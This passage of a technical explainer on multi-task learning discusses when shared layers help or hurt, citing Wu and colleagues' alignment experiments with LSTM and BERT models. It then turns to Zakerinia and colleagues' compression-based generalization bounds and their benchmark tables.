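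Whether training tasks can be diverse also depends on the number of tasks relative to the number of features. If each task has one output, fewer than k tasks can't cover k feature directions. Aliakbarpour and colleagues' result for linear features has the same threshold.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on six text-classification tasks using an LSTM, and tuned the shared layer's size between 5 and 500. The joint network did best with 100 dimensions, while the best sizes for the six separate networks totaled 1,205.

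| Task | Best size alone | Accuracy alone | Accuracy jointly, size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (Stanford treebank) | 200 | 82.3 | 90.8 |
| Movie reviews (MR) | 200 | 76.4 | 96.0 |
| Customer reviews | 5 | 73.2 | 78.7 |
| Subjective or objective | 200 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Opinions | 500 | 86.7 | 87.0 |
| Type of question | 100 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

The only task unrelated to opinion, classifying questions by type, lost 7 points. The gain of almost 20 points on MR is suspiciously large. The Stanford treebank annotates sentences from the same collection of movie reviews, so the joint network may have seen some of MR's test sentences during training. Without the two movie tasks, joint training raised one score clearly and lowered two.

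Even when two tasks have nearly the same best model, differences in their inputs can make one harm the other. Suppose two linear tasks have almost identical weights and share a layer that passes on a single feature, so one set of weights has to serve both. If the source task's inputs hardly vary in some direction, errors in that direction barely increase its loss, so the shared weights can be poor there, even though the target's inputs may vary mostly in that direction. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a source helped when its inputs varied in the same directions as the target's, but a source with the same weights and differently distributed inputs hurt until it had a great many examples.

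They also proved how much source data is enough to guarantee a gain, but the result applies only to very similar tasks. With enough source examples, the relative error in the target's weights is at most 6c plus a term for noise. Here c is the sine of the angle between the two tasks' weights, multiplied by a factor for how unevenly the target's inputs vary. That factor is at least 1, so keeping 6c below 0.1 requires an angle of less than one degree.

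Their remedy is to give each task its own matrix, which transforms the word vectors before they enter the shared layer. With the pretrained language model BERT, the matrices raised the average score on five GLUE tasks by 2.35 percent compared with joint training without them. When the tasks were trained in pairs, the matrices improved 7 of the 10 pairs.

Researchers can measure alignment before joint training. Wu and colleagues defined a similarity score for two tasks from the directions in which their word vectors vary, and computed it for all 15 pairs of the six text tasks. Adding the matrices raised the score for every pair and the accuracy for 13 of them, by up to 4.1 percent. This shows that alignment can be improved and that doing so usually helps, but not that the score identifies which pairs gain from joint training. The score also ignores the labels, so two tasks on the same sentences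 with unrelated labels would be scored as perfectly aligned.

### Bounds below one

Most of the bounds so far exceed 1 for real networks, and since an error rate can't be higher than 1, they guarantee nothing. Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, obtained smaller bounds by compressing the trained networks.

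With b bits, one can name at most 2^b different functions. If a coding scheme chosen before training can describe all n trained networks in b bits, the learner has in effect chosen among few functions, however many parameters the networks have. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then work as in the finite case, with the number of bits in place of the number of maps and heads:

average true error ≤ average training error + √( ( b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / 2nm )

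The scheme gives shorter descriptions a larger share of the permitted failure probability δ, so the bound can use the length of the description that training produced.

Zakerinia and colleagues shorten the descriptions by training each network as a fixed random starting point plus a weighted sum of a few directions in the space of all parameters. A fixed random matrix expands a short list of trainable numbers into each direction. The tasks share these lists, but each has its own weights. In their experiment with 60 product-review tasks, each network has 13,730 parameters. The method uses 5 directions with 60 trainable numbers each and 5 weights per task, so 600 numbers describe all 60 networks. That is 10 numbers per task, compared with the 50 that a task trained alone needed to reach the same accuracy. This is k + W/n again, with k = 5, W = 300 and n = 60.

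After rounding and compression, the 600 numbers took 2,320 bits, or 39 per task, compared with 216 for a network trained alone. Each task had about 2,000 examples. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives a gap of at most 0.08 between the average training error and the true average error. The average training error was 0.139, so the true average error is at most 0.22. A sharper version of the inequality lowers this bound to 0.203.

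Five other benchmarks gave the following limits on the average error, with convolutional networks for the images unless the table names another kind:

| Tasks | Number | Examples each | Limit, separate training | Limit, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of product reviews | 60 | 2,000 | 0.332 | 0.203 |
| Income from census data, by region | 60 | 900 | 0.566 | 0.388 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 30 | 2,000 | 0.612 | 0.196 |
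| Digits with permuted labels | 30 | 2,000 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Photographs, 3 classes per task | 100 | 453 | 0.874 | 0.527 |
| Photographs, 10 classes per task | 100 | 450 | 0.994 | 0.830 |
| Photographs, 10 classes, pretrained vision transformer | 30 | 1,250 | 0.905 | 0.658 |

All the joint limits are below 1, but guessing is a fairer comparison. A coin flip has an error of 0.5 on a yes/no task, so the joint limit of 0.388 for census data is useful, unlike the separate limit of 0.566. With ten equally common classes, guessing has an error of 0.9, only slightly above the joint limit of 0.830.

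Of these benchmarks, the digits with permuted labels come closest to tasks with different outputs. All the tasks use images from one source, but each renames the ten digits in its own way. Joint training reduced the numbers needed per task from 300 to 167, the smallest reduction on any benchmark. When the tasks instead shuffled some of the pixels and kept the labels, joint training reduced them from 400 to 32.

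The limits don't prove that joint training beats separate training. On the product reviews, Zakerinia and colleagues set a target of 75 percent accuracy, which was 90 percent of what ordinary single-task networks achieved. Those networks therefore had an error of roughly 0.17, which is below the joint guarantee of 0.203. The guarantee is also only an average over the 60 tasks.

The method requires no knowledge of how the tasks are related. One trains the networks, counts the bits and calculates the bound from the total. The proof does not compare the outputs of different tasks, so it would also cover tasks with different label sets, with the bits for each head added to the total. But Zakerinia and colleagues tried the method on no text other than the product reviews, which all have the same two labels.

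Large heads would make the bound loose for more varied tasks. The CCG supertagging head has 129,785 parameters. If each took one bit and each of the 39,604 sentences counted as one example, this head alone would put the bound on the task's gap at 1.07. Compressing the head to a tenth of a bit per parameter would lower the bound to 0.34.
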